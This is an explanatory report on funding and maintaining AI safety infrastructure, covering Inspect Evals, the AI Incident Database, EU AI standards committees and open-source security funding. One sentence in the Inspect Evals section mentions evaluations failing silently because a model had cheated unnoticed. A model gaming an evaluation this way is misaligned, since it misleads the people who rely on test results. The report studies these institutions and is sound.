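Inspect Evals is an example of an AI safety project that reached this point even though people value it. It began in May 2024 as a few examples for users of the Inspect software and launched officially that November. The UK AI Security Institute, Arcadia Impact (a London non-profit) and Canada's Vector Institute created it. It grew through five-week cohorts of volunteers, who checked new code against published results.

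That system was good at adding evaluations, with more than 70 by July 2025 and more than 90 by September. But checking an evaluation against published results only shows whether it matched them on that day, and the volunteer who wrote the code had usually left by the time something changed. Abbas and colleagues, who ran the project, warned that a central collection could also spread its errors to everyone who used it.

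In September 2025 the team asked users what was wrong, and six staff members of the UK institute and two of CAISI, its American counterpart, replied in detail. Arcadia Impact summarised their complaints in a funding appeal on Manifund, a donation website. Some evaluations crashed. Others failed silently because tools were badly configured or a model had cheated unnoticed. Some evaluations stopped working entirely when Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, released version 4.0.0 of its data library. Users did not trust the code, so they ran their own checks, which wasted time and duplicated one another's work.

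According to the appeal, Arcadia had also asked the UK institute to pay for 3.0 full-time staff, up from 1.5. Capacity instead fell to 1.2 because the institute had budget constraints and the contract now had to include value added tax. The contract was worth £53,000 for September to November.

Arcadia wanted to answer new pull requests and bug reports within three days. It calculated from past data that doing so more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering time, but it expected to have less than 45. The appeal doesn't give a period for these hours, but they are almost certainly weekly, because 1.2 full-time staff at 37.5 hours a week work 45 hours, and several of the engineers listed in the appeal each worked between 10 and 30 hours a week.

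On that reading, 68 hours a week across 90 evaluations is about 45 minutes each, or 39 hours a year. Some of this time went to reviewing new evaluations, so keeping an old one working took less. Still, every volunteer who added an evaluation and left after five weeks created a small amount of maintenance work that would continue indefinitely. At the same ratio, 120 evaluations would need 91 hours a week, twice what Arcadia expected to have.

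Arcadia asked for $50,000 to get through the three months. That would raise the budget to about £90,000, enough for the three full-time staff it had originally requested. Arcadia warned that without the money, either most reviews and repairs would stop or the project would lose much of its management. Several people who distribute grants through Manifund provided the money. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research gave $10,000, and Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over in the long term, and Hobbhahn suggested funding of hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

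The appeal listed CAISI, the research organisation RAND and the evaluation group METR among the users, yet the only contract in its budget was with the UK institute. All of these organisations benefited, but only the UK institute paid, and it then cut back as use was growing. An appeal for funds naturally stresses the shortage, and some contributors praised how quickly the team replied. Anthony Duong, for example, got reviews within three working days for five of six pull requests (83%, just above Arcadia's target), though this was before the staff shortage.

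Some related software depends on even shorter-term funding. Inspect Evals now directs Terminal-Bench users to a separate package by Meridian Labs, which helps develop Inspect. According to Manifund's *1 month full time contributing software to inspect*, Meridian built that package from code by Duong, who depended on short grants.

### From a collection to a register

Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations on 8 May 2026, when its collection held more than 120. Authors now keep their code in their own repositories and submit a short file that gives its location. The existing evaluations stay in the collection.

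Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains the change by two trade-offs, one of which is between stable results and ease of use. Pinning every evaluation's dependencies would keep its results reproducible, but two evaluations that need incompatible versions of the same library couldn't be installed together. Running each evaluation in its own sealed environment would avoid this conflict, but would make the collection more awkward to use and develop. Under the new system, people install each evaluation separately, so updating one can't break another.

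The other trade-off is between quality and openness. Users want reliable evaluations, and the team knew of no easy way to guarantee reliability without thorough checks. Checking every submission this way discouraged contributors and took more work as the collection grew. The team cites Helm, a tool for installing software on groups of servers, whose users had also shared their packages in one collection until it became too big to maintain. They then moved to separate repositories with a central index.

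The register has fewer conditions for entry:

| Check | Code in the old collection | Evaluations on the register |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will it run? | Maintainers and contributors tested it | Claude, Anthropic's model, reads the code for the necessary parts |
| Does it reproduce published scores? | Contributors compared them, and the team reviewed the work | The author may report results |
| Does it meet the quality guidelines? | A condition of entry | Optional, with information for users planned |
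| Is it malicious? | Human review of the code | Claude looks for theft of passwords and other dangers, and maintainers can overrule it |
| Who repairs it? | The collection's maintainers and contributors | The author |

The register therefore leaves much of the checking to authors and users. Inspect Evals tells users they can decide how much the quality scores matter. A large institute can run its own tests, as the British and American ones did, but a student is more likely to assume that a listed evaluation works.

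Leaving users to check evaluations themselves wastes effort when many of them use the same one. If a proper check takes ten hours and 20 organisations each do one, they spend 200 hours on work a central team could have done in ten. But a central check of an evaluation that nobody runs wastes ten hours. It is probably best to check the most popular evaluations centrally and leave the rest to their users. The team is considering minimum standards for the register, though it hasn't proposed to vary them by popularity.

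Each entry on the register points to one exact version of the author's code. This protects users from unexpected changes, including malicious ones, but it also preserves mistakes. If an author corrects a wrong answer, people who follow the register will keep getting the old one until somebody submits an update. The author's code may also install packages whose versions nobody has pinned, so an attack like the one on xz could still reach users through them.

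The older evaluations still need repairs, but the team has limited who can make them. After the May change, the project's contribution guide still welcomed bug fixes from everyone. By 25 September, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), the project accepted pull requests only from contributors it had approved in advance. Everyone else can report a fault and upload records of the failed run. The team no longer has to review strangers' code, but it has to write the repairs itself. This may be a good trade now that AI can draft a patch quickly, because a record of the failure is harder to fake and more useful than a patch of unknown quality. The workflows listed by Inspect Evals already include instructions for AI agents, one of which takes a failed test and proposes a fix.

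The maintainer has also changed. Jay Bailey, the technical lead, mentioned a restructuring in an online comment while Arcadia still held the British contract. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, lists the maintainer as Generality Labs, a London non-profit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks. It lists the UK institute as the package's author and a founding contributor to the project, but lists no current funder.

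The project still seems to be maintained, though users are unlikely to notice this kind of work unless it stops. Its version number went from 0.22 to 0.30 in two months. The collection did not support the recent Python 3.14 in September, but as of November all but one of its evaluations should run on it. The exception, a test of scientific knowledge, needs a library that the collection installs only on older versions of Python.

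### The AI Incident Database outgrows its categories

Incident records don't depend on software in the way evaluations do. The AI Incident Database has had more trouble with its categories, unfinished labelling and the growing cost of serving readers.

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. Two years after its public launch, the editors had a backlog of submissions that did not meet its definition of an incident because they described a danger that had not yet harmed or nearly harmed anyone. The editors thought many of these were worth keeping. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), McGregor, Paeth and Lam proposed a separate category of "issues" for them, and "variants" for cases where the same system repeatedly causes similar harm. The database had about 1,800 reports at the time, and grew to more than 3,000 by 2024 and 5,000 by January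 2026.

New categories didn't remove the need for judgement. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe cases that still caused difficulty:

- *Unclear timing.* In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts came into use, and the harm continued after the accusations, since many children went into foster care.
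- *Repeated harm.* The Dutch case could be one incident or thousands. Road accidents involving the same model of self-driving car raise the same problem, especially when an official investigation groups them without distinguishing details.
- *Harm to society.* YouTube reportedly recommended more videos alleging election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It's hard to name a person whom this injured.
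- *Missing facts.* Editors work mainly from news reports and court documents, which may not identify the AI system or establish that it caused the harm.

A larger budget would pay for more editing hours but wouldn't settle these questions. Definitions also change after editors have applied them. The team planned to align its "issues" with "hazards", the OECD's term for similar cases.

Detailed labelling has lagged behind collection. In 2024, the database had more than 750 incidents, of which 214 (at most 29%) were labelled by type of harm and 188 (at most 25%) by technical cause. Some of the gap is deliberate, since the harm labels were meant as an illustration and some incidents involve no technical failure. But counts of harm types from the labelled incidents partly reflect which cases the annotators chose or had time for.

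McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would also collect and share incidents, but in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) he concludes that this has not happened as hoped. The companies with the best information have a strong reason not to write it down, because people suing them could obtain the records. He thinks governments find it politically easier to collect security flaws than harms, since records of harm can expose powerful companies to lawsuits. New laws in California and the European Union require companies to report incidents to the authorities, but only the most serious ones. The database therefore still does much of the collecting that McGregor, its founder, expected others to share.

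### What sponsors would get

Popularity has made the AI Incident Database (AIID) more expensive to run. McGregor (2026) reports in *Funding the AIID* that the database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025. The month after it had traffic equivalent to nearly 80,000 downloads, use exceeded what the servers could handle for free. McGregor suspects that AI agents account for some of that use.

Some of the people who benefit from the database clearly have money. McGregor found that a Google search for its web address returned a first page full of adverts from other companies, which were paying Google rather than the database to reach its readers.

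McGregor doubts that philanthropy suits maintenance, and invites donors to prove him wrong. Grants usually fund work that has an end date and produces a new result, and maintenance does neither. The rescue of Inspect Evals is partial evidence against him, since donors paid for reviews and repairs. But they paid for only three months, and two of them said that somebody else should do it in future.

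His preferred source is the industry that sells advice and software for governance, risk and compliance. In January 2026 the organisation behind the database announced a one-year trial with a limited number of independent AI safety and compliance organisations, led by the company Trustible. Sponsors would get "direct input" into the database's development, early and guaranteed access to its data, and opportunities to promote their brands.

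Direct input from sponsors could be harmless or even helpful, since companies that use the data every day know which search tools are missing and which fields are inconsistent. But a compliance company sells protection against AI failures, so it benefits if incidents look numerous and serious, and if the categories match the risks its product covers. Such a sponsor could skew the database without demanding that editors accept a doubtful case. For example, if it asked them to spend the next six months on hiring software, the database would then appear to show a wave of incidents in hiring.

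AI developers would arguably make worse sponsors, because they would want to keep their own failures out of the database. A compliance company has less reason to hide incidents, unless they involve its clients. The one-year limit also helps, because the organisation can drop the arrangement if it goes badly. But a small organisation with rising bills may find it hard to refuse its largest sponsor, and the announcement doesn't describe any rule that keeps sponsors out of editorial decisions.

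Such a rule would be easy to write. Sponsors could propose features but not vote on incidents, and the database could publish their requests and mark any labelling they paid for. Early access also needs a limit. The public loses little if sponsors see new data a day before everyone else, but if the delay grows to months because companies will pay more for a longer head start, the newest part of the database becomes a club good.

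### A warning from the CVE list

The founders of the AI Incident Database modelled it partly on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme. Since 1999, CVE has given each publicly known software flaw a standard number, so that companies, governments and security researchers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs CVE with US government funding.

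On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned board members of the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme that its contract to run the programme would expire the next day. Security companies and public agencies around the world used the programme's ID numbers for software vulnerabilities but had no replacement ready. That night, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency extended the contract for 11 months. Some board members announced a new foundation intended to end the programme's dependence on a single government.

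The programme's wide use had not protected its finances, because the other users had left one patron to pay. Inspect Evals had the same weakness on a much smaller scale when its British contract shrank. The AI Incident Database may spread the risk by recruiting several sponsors, but it then has to satisfy all of them.

The government that funded the CVE list had a good reason to find the money overnight, because losing the list would have disrupted its own daily work. Neither AI project can count on a funder having such a reason. Inspect Evals is useful to government testers, but they could run their own copies of the code for a while. If the AI Incident Database stopped adding reports, the old ones would still be available to download, and many of its users might not notice for months.

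## Volunteers on standards and safety-framework committees

One editor can approve a new report for the AI Incident Database, but a formal standard needs agreement among dozens or hundreds of people, many of them from competing companies. The committee doesn't pay them, but most have a salary from elsewhere, and many are helping to write a standard that their employers will later have to follow. A company may therefore gain far more from the wording of a standard than a programmer gains from an accepted patch.

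### How a consensus committee works

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, lets anyone join a working group's mailing list and submit a draft. The group argues about the draft by email and at three meetings a year. When the chair judges that there is "rough consensus", meaning support from well over half of the active participants, the draft goes to a steering group of about twenty experienced members. They ask the whole organisation for final comments before publication.

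Joining is harder at JTC 21, the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act. It belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. An expert normally joins through a national body, which charges a membership fee, and a company with offices in several countries can join in each of them. The work then goes through six stages:

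1. *Request.* The European Commission asks for standards on particular parts of the law.
2. *Drafting.* Experts in working groups write the text. At this stage they speak for themselves and their employers.
3. *Enquiry.* National bodies publish the draft for comment. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone with an interest in a member country may comment, even without joining the national body.
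4. *Vote.* The national bodies vote, each after consulting a "mirror committee" of its own members.
5. *Citation.* The Commission checks the standard against the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a *harmonised standard*, and the law presumes that a company following it meets the matching legal requirements.
6. *Revision.* The committee deals with remaining problems in a later version.

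Experts or their employers usually pay for travel and hotels. Four European associations, which represent consumers, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses, have a right to take part and receive EU grants to do so, but they cannot vote.

### Waiting for the other side to give way

In the waiting games described earlier, people put off a job in the hope that somebody else will do it. Committee members may do plenty of work and still put off agreeing, because each hopes the others will accept its preferred design.

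A textbook version has two companies with equally good proposals. The company whose proposal becomes the standard gains $W$, the other gains $L$, and each month of argument costs each of them $c$. If neither has an advantage and both leave the date of their surrender partly to chance, the average delay is

$$\frac{W-L}{2c}$$

Suppose the winner gains £10 million, the loser gains £4 million, and each month of argument costs each side £500,000. The two sides will argue for six months on average and spend £6 million between them, which equals the difference between winning and losing. Each ends up with £4 million on average, the same as if it had given in on the first day. If they had tossed a coin at the start, each would have averaged £7 million.

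A coin toss is less attractive when one proposal is better than the other. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) studies committees in which only a proposal's sponsor knows how good it is. The sponsor of a good proposal holds out longer, so waiting favors the better proposal. This isn't always worth the delay, and an immediate random choice is sometimes better. A neutral person who can break deadlocks may improve on both methods, even without knowing which proposal is best. Farrell and Simcoe also found that reducing members' vested interests (making $W-L$ smaller) shortens the delay and can strengthen their incentive to improve their proposals.

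Companies can also bargain. In the model that Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, built for his study of the IETF, the member with the best technology makes an offer, which may include a concession such as cheaper patent licences. Another member accepts if

$$\pi(x,0)+\gamma b \ge \beta V$$

Here $\pi(x,0)$ is what a loser gains from a standard of quality $x$, $b$ is what the winner gives up in the concession, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the share of $b$ that the loser gains. The right-hand side is the value of continuing to argue. Some delay is efficient in this model because the technology improves while people talk. The delay becomes excessive only if both members care whose design wins and concessions are wasteful ($\gamma<1$).

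### Eight more months at the IETF

The IETF was a good place to test these ideas because it keeps its drafts and emails in public archives and because its makeup changed quickly. The private sector's share of participants grew from about half in 1993 to over 80% in 2001, as the internet became commercial.

Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts submitted to IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003, and analysed mainly those revised at least once. He measured commercial conflict by the "suit-to-beard ratio", the percentage of organisations on a group's mailing list whose email addresses ended in .com or .net. He then compared standards, which products are meant to follow, with documents that only give information or describe experiments. Companies have little reason to fight over the second kind, but it goes through the same review. If commercial groups were slow merely because their technology was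 complicated, both kinds of document should have taken them longer.

Standards took 774 days on average from first draft to last revision, and the other documents took 595. The gap widened as groups became more commercial:

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point of private-sector participation | Extra days for a 30-point rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 7.8 | 234 |
| Standards matched with similar documents | 6.8 | 204 |
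| Documents from the same working group | 5.4 | 162 |
| Allowing for drafts that switched from one kind to the other | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards alone, without the comparison documents | 4.2 | 126 |

The growth of private-sector participation in the 1990s added almost eight months to the time taken to develop a typical standard, according to the main estimate. The effect was larger for software close to the user, where companies had products to protect, than for the internet's basic infrastructure, which was already settled.

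The measure is crude, since an email address shows who employs someone but not what that employer wants. The comparison also assumes that nobody fights over informational documents, although a small amount of conflict there would make the true effect larger. The estimates vary by a factor of three, but all of them point the same way. They say little about whether the slower standards were worse, because an argument can also improve a design. (The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2012.)

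Simcoe's results cast doubt on the hope that independent experts will speed up standard-setting. Standards took longer than informational documents, and this delay was about five months greater for authors from universities and non-profits than for company authors. The gap shrank to three months and was no longer statistically significant when he compared documents from the same group. His explanation is that an academic with one proposal has little to trade, whereas a company can give way on one standard in return for support on another.

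### The committee writing Europe's AI standards

JTC 21 began work in 2021. Smith writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that it has grown to hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and calls it the largest and most inclusive committee anyone in the field has seen. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended.

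For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), campaigners against corporate lobbying searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to belong:

| Employer | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society groups | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together accounted for 55% of the members. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies, but most of those companies had one member each, while Microsoft and IBM each had four.

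A March 2025 survey by the committee's inclusiveness group gave the opposite result. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The full results are on a platform that requires a login. Much of the disagreement could come from how the consultants were classified. If the campaigners had counted them as independent, industry's share would have fallen from 55% to 38%. Both counts may also be skewed, because consultants have good reason to advertise committee work on LinkedIn and people who care about inclusiveness are more likely to answer a survey about it.

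Neither count measures influence very well. An official of one national AI committee told the campaigners that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text. Another expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made the same point and turned out to "have the same line manager".

The standards matter most for "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring, education or courts. Their lateness has helped to change the law itself:

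| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| May 2023 | The Commission asks for standards by April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final AI Act |
| April 2025 | The committee misses the deadline |
| August 2025 | It misses a second deadline, which the Commission had set in June |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, aiming to finish by the end of 2026 |
| June 2026 | EU governments give final approval to a postponement of the high-risk rules |
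| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard appears in the Official Journal |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will apply (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products will apply (originally August 2027) |

EN 18286, the only standard published so far, covers quality management in companies that provide AI systems. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the rest as still under development. The draft on risk management was open for public comment in Germany until 11 November, and DIN (2026) sells copies from €173.40. The committee will still have comments to sort out after that date, so it is unlikely to finish everything by the end of the year.

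CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures, which gave the six most delayed drafts to a small group of already active experts. If the public enquiry on a draft goes well, the national bodies also skip their final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. A separate calendar sets strict deadlines for settling comments. These rules leave fewer opportunities to block a standard, but companies may have to follow a text with known faults until it is revised.

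### What held the standards up

The committee had plenty of members but probably too few people drafting. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs a consortium on AI quality, lists the standards organisations' limited resources among the causes of the delay. Yet CEN and CENELEC responded by giving the work to a smaller group of people who were already involved. That response makes more sense if hundreds of people were struggling to agree on a text than if there were too few volunteers.

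**Conflicts of interest.** The best-documented dispute was over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI within an organisation. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that large technology companies, mainly American, pushed for JTC 21 to adopt it, and that the argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. A company that already follows the standard would save money if Europe adopted it, so $W-L$ was large in this dispute.

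The Commission concluded that the international standard deals with risks to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights, which was a serious objection to copying it. One expert said that the standard's definition of risk would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. The dispute over copying it may therefore have produced a better standard, as Farrell and Simcoe's theory allows.

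Some of the campaigners' sources suspected big companies of stalling on purpose, though nobody has published proof. In the textbook formula, the delay grows as $c$ shrinks, and a company that expects the law not to apply until the standards are ready may lose very little from another month of argument. But companies also need the standards, because without them it is more expensive to show that they comply.

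Smith points out that the Commission asked for standards in areas with no established good practice to write down. Earlier harmonised standards covered matters such as whether a toy catches fire, but the new ones have to cover discrimination, and somebody must decide how much bias is too much. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together.

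The timetable made this harder. The Commission's original deadline of April 2025 allowed 23 months for a whole set of standards, and the final text of the law was available for only the last nine. The average IETF standard took more than 25 months from first draft to last revision, and most IETF standards covered a single technical protocol. Even a committee without internal conflict would probably have missed the deadline.

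Difficulty and an unrealistic deadline best explain the overall pattern. If conflict had been the main cause, the most disputed standard, on quality management, would probably have finished last, but it finished first despite losing a year. It also had the most international work to build on. This is a weak test, because only one standard has been finished and the Commission's verdict on ISO/IEC 42001 may have helped to settle the argument. Conflict still seems to have added months, and possibly more than a year for quality management. A hard subject also doesn't explain every delay in European standards, since Smith notes that the revision of one for cement has taken over a decade.

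A study like Simcoe's could give a firmer answer, but it would need the affiliations and meeting records that CEN and CENELEC keep private. The European Ombudsman took up this problem after a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, and on 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make the standards process more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

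### Industry's case for its seats

The Commission defends industry's place on the committee. Turning a legal duty into a technical specification requires people who know how companies build AI systems, and most of them work for such companies. Private companies will also be the standards' main users. The campaigners want rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such rules would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider.

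This is a good argument against banning industry experts, but it gives little reason to hide who employs them. A committee could let a Microsoft engineer draft a clause and still publish the name of the engineer's employer, and it could require consultants to name the clients paying for their time. Asked about publishing such details, the Commission said the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model would need study. The two organisations' members sell the finished standards, which explains why they guard the drafts, but they don't sell lists of committee members' employers.

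Expertise also doesn't settle every question. An engineer can explain how to measure whether a hiring system rejects more women than men, but has no special authority to say what difference is acceptable.

### Two lighter models

Organisations can work much faster when their standards don't need legal force. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its list of common security flaws in websites, published its first Top 10 for LLM applications in August 2023. Nearly 500 people joined the project, and more than 125 contributed actively. They described 43 possible risks of software built on large language models, then cut the list to ten over several rounds of voting. A second edition followed in November 2024.

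OWASP doesn't pay the contributors, though many work for security companies, and sponsors help with the shared costs. The contributors could agree quickly because little depended on the result. A company whose preferred risk misses the top ten loses some publicity but doesn't have to redesign a product. Voting also lets a majority overrule anyone who refuses to compromise.

The votes measure what practitioners worry about, not how often each failure happens or how much damage it does. Security companies also have a reason to promote risks that their products address. OWASP's older list for websites is based partly on test results from real applications, and incident records could eventually provide similar evidence for language models.

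MLCommons, a consortium whose members include large technology companies, released the safety benchmark AILuminate in December 2024. Its working group of company staff, academics and others defined twelve kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation, and outside suppliers wrote the test prompts. The benchmark has 24,000 English prompts, half of them hidden from developers. A set of language models judges the answers, and each system receives one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". A French version followed two months later.

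| | JTC 21 | OWASP's list | AILuminate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes it | Experts who join through national bodies | Anyone who volunteers | A working group, with prompts from suppliers |
| Who pays | Mostly employers, plus EU grants to four associations | Contributors' employers and sponsors | Mostly the consortium's members |
| Speed | First standard cited 41 months after the request | 15 months between the first two editions | French version two months after the English |
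| What somebody checks | Whether the text fits the law | Whether contributors rank a risk highly | Whether the automatic judges agree with people |

Unlike a list of risks, AILuminate produces a result that others can test. Its makers can measure how often the automatic judges disagree with human ones. But a good grade shows only that a model handled single prompts of the chosen kinds, and the model may behave worse in a long conversation. Some companies that pay for the benchmark also sell the models it grades, and hiding half the prompts doesn't stop them from influencing which hazards it covers.

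The EU has tried a middle course for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It appointed independent chairs, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, to write a code of practice after hearing from companies and others. The process ran from autumn 2024 to July 2025. The chairs were rather like Farrell and Simcoe's neutral tie-breaker, since they could choose a wording without everyone's consent. But model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, which other groups could not attend, so the chairs were not shielded from industry. The code is voluntary, and following it doesn't bring the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does.

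### Paying independent experts to attend

If employers' interests are the problem, one remedy is to pay people who don't work for an employer with a stake in the standard. StandICT, an EU-funded programme, does this through fellowships that pay European information technology specialists to work on standards committees, including those for AI. Specialists apply through open calls, and the amounts suit a defined contribution over some months better than years of attendance.

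StandICT reports on what its fellows contributed. These reports show where the money went, but not whether the fellows' work changed a standard or whether they would have attended without the funding. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won a fellowship with those who narrowly missed one, by counting how many of their proposed changes were included in the published standards.

The EU gives the small-business association an average of €1.65 million a year, the consumer association €1.37 million, the environmental association €833,000 and the trade-union association €366,000, for work on standards of every kind. The Commission reports that the associations' technical work has increased along with the funding. At JTC 21, the small-business association leads the working group on risk and quality management, the consumer association has experts in every working group, and the trade-union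 association leads the inclusiveness group. The environmental association mostly watches, although its grant is more than twice the trade unions', so a larger grant doesn't guarantee that an association will be active in a particular committee.

A convenor runs the meetings and helps decide when the group has reached consensus, so one funded person in that role may matter more than several who only attend. But the associations still can't vote, and a trade union representative described consolidating comments while taking part in meetings as a full-time job. One non-profit's expert needed nine months just to get access to the documents, so a fellowship of a few months could end before its holder had read the draft.

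## Funding models that have closed similar gaps

Fellowships for committee experts are small compared with what companies, governments and foundations have spent on open source software. Most funders publish the total they spent and a list of what the recipients did, which doesn't show what would have happened without the money. This makes it hard to tell whether the money closed a gap, meaning that people did necessary work they would otherwise have left undone, and kept doing it for as long as users needed it.

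### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free program that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL made public on 7 April 2014, let attackers steal a website's secret keys and its users' passwords. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that 24–55% of popular encrypted websites were exposed. At the time, OpenSSL had no full-time developers, received about $2,000 a year in donations and had nearly 1,500 unresolved problem reports.

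Within weeks of the Heartbleed bug's disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to pay for neglected software that the internet depends on. Nineteen companies promised almost $4 million, according to OpenForum Europe's *More than a year after Heartbleed, has anything changed*. A steering group that included the backers chose the projects, with advice from outside security experts, and started with OpenSSL and two other programs. The Initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an independent audit of the code, and other donations paid for two more developers. eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* reports that the Initiative refused to disclose how much each project received, so outsiders can't work out what the results cost.

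Walden's figures describe a project that changed a great deal:

| | Before Heartbleed | Afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full-time developers | 0 | 4 (December 2014) |
| Changes to the code per month | 46 | About 169 |
| People making changes each month | 7 | About 21 |
| Security flaws reported per year | 4 | 30 (2014–16) |
| Automated tests | 42 | 152 (2019) |

The rise in reported OpenSSL flaws was a good sign, because people were mostly finding old ones. Only five of the 91 flaws found between 2014 and 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. Over the next three years, reports fell to about seven a year, and the flaws were less serious. OpenSSL had looked fairly safe before 2014 partly because few people were checking it, and a benchmark with no reported errors may look reliable for the same reason.

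Most of the gains lasted at least until Walden's data ended in 2019, but it is less clear how much of the improvement came from the Initiative's money. The publicity from Heartbleed also attracted help. Walden counts 51 people who contributed code before Heartbleed and 554 who contributed after, though 60% of the 554 made only one change. Activity rose immediately, probably before the money could have had much effect. The main clean-up of the code began in February 2015, after the project had spent ten months building a team, writing rules and planning. Publicity may therefore have produced the first burst of work, while paid staff may have done the tedious part. But this is only one project, and there is no similar unfunded project to compare it with.

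The audit seems to have contributed less than the staff did. Only one report of a flaw credits the audit team. Sixteen reports name a method, and in every case it is fuzzing, which means running software on random input. Nine of those used a free Google service. However, the auditors examined a version that the team had already cleaned up.

The rescue did not permanently solve OpenSSL's workload problem either. Poireault (2026) reports in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that its security inbox has gone from about nine messages a month to about 70. A team that could handle the earlier volume may now be far too small.

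### Alpha-Omega's security engineers

The Linux Foundation now does this kind of work through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and an associated fund, Alpha-Omega, started in 2022. Alpha-Omega's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) names Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Microsoft as funders and puts that year's grants at nearly $4.5 million, though a revised Alpha-Omega post (2025) puts them at nearly $6 million. In 2025 the fund spent $5.8 million on 14 projects, or about $410,000 each, according to OpenSSF (2026). The donors help choose the recipients. AWS says they work with maintainers and security experts to direct money to the most critical projects.

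In March 2026 Anthropic, AWS, Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub, and OpenAI promised another $12.5 million. Several of these companies sell the AI models that people use to fill maintainers' inboxes, so they are partly paying for a problem they helped create. ITOps Times reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, welcomed OpenSSF's ability to help but said in the announcement that funding alone won't solve the problem.

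Since May 2026 Alpha-Omega has paid for "security engineers in residence", who work inside the organisations responsible for programming languages and other widely used software. They check reports, help to write fixes and deal with emergencies. The first contracts lasted six months, and the fund has renewed the programme for another six. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* lists 26 engineers in 11 groups of projects and estimates that they will have "validated, triaged or remediated" about 7,300 findings in six months. That number is a weak measure of repair, because Alpha-Omega extrapolated it from surveys that each covered two weeks, and it counts findings that were only triaged as well as those that were fixed.

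The results from Drupal, a free program for building websites, are more concrete. Its security team published 256 advisories between June and October 2026, more than in the previous 30 months combined. That is about 51 a month, up from fewer than nine. An advisory tells users about a flaw and normally how to remove it, so it is much closer to a finished repair than to an unread report. But AI tools were also finding flaws faster, and the summary doesn't include the number of reports still waiting, so the backlog may have grown despite the extra staff.

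Another approach is to check AI findings before maintainers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Maintainers still had to deal with an average of 16 or 17 reports per project, but someone else had paid for the sorting.

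Some of the newest corporate money may buy less of a public good. Poireault lists five industry initiatives announced within about two months in 2026. The $5 billion initiative from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat is meant to meet the needs of Red Hat's business customers. Other users will benefit only as far as the company shares the repairs with the original projects.

### Germany's contracts for maintenance

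The German government buys software maintenance through its Sovereign Tech Fund, which started in 2022 with about €2.55 million. The budget rose to €11.5 million in 2023 and €19.5 million in 2024, when the fund became part of a new Sovereign Tech Agency. *Organizing Public Support for Open Digital Infrastructure* (Lührsen, Heimstädt and Gegenhuber, 2025) reports on an independently funded 18-month study of the agency. The agency's staff take applications but also look for important projects that haven't applied. They consider how widely people use the software, how much it matters to society, and whether it lacks money or has other weaknesses. A typical contract is worth €200,000 to €1 million and lasts from six months to just over two years.

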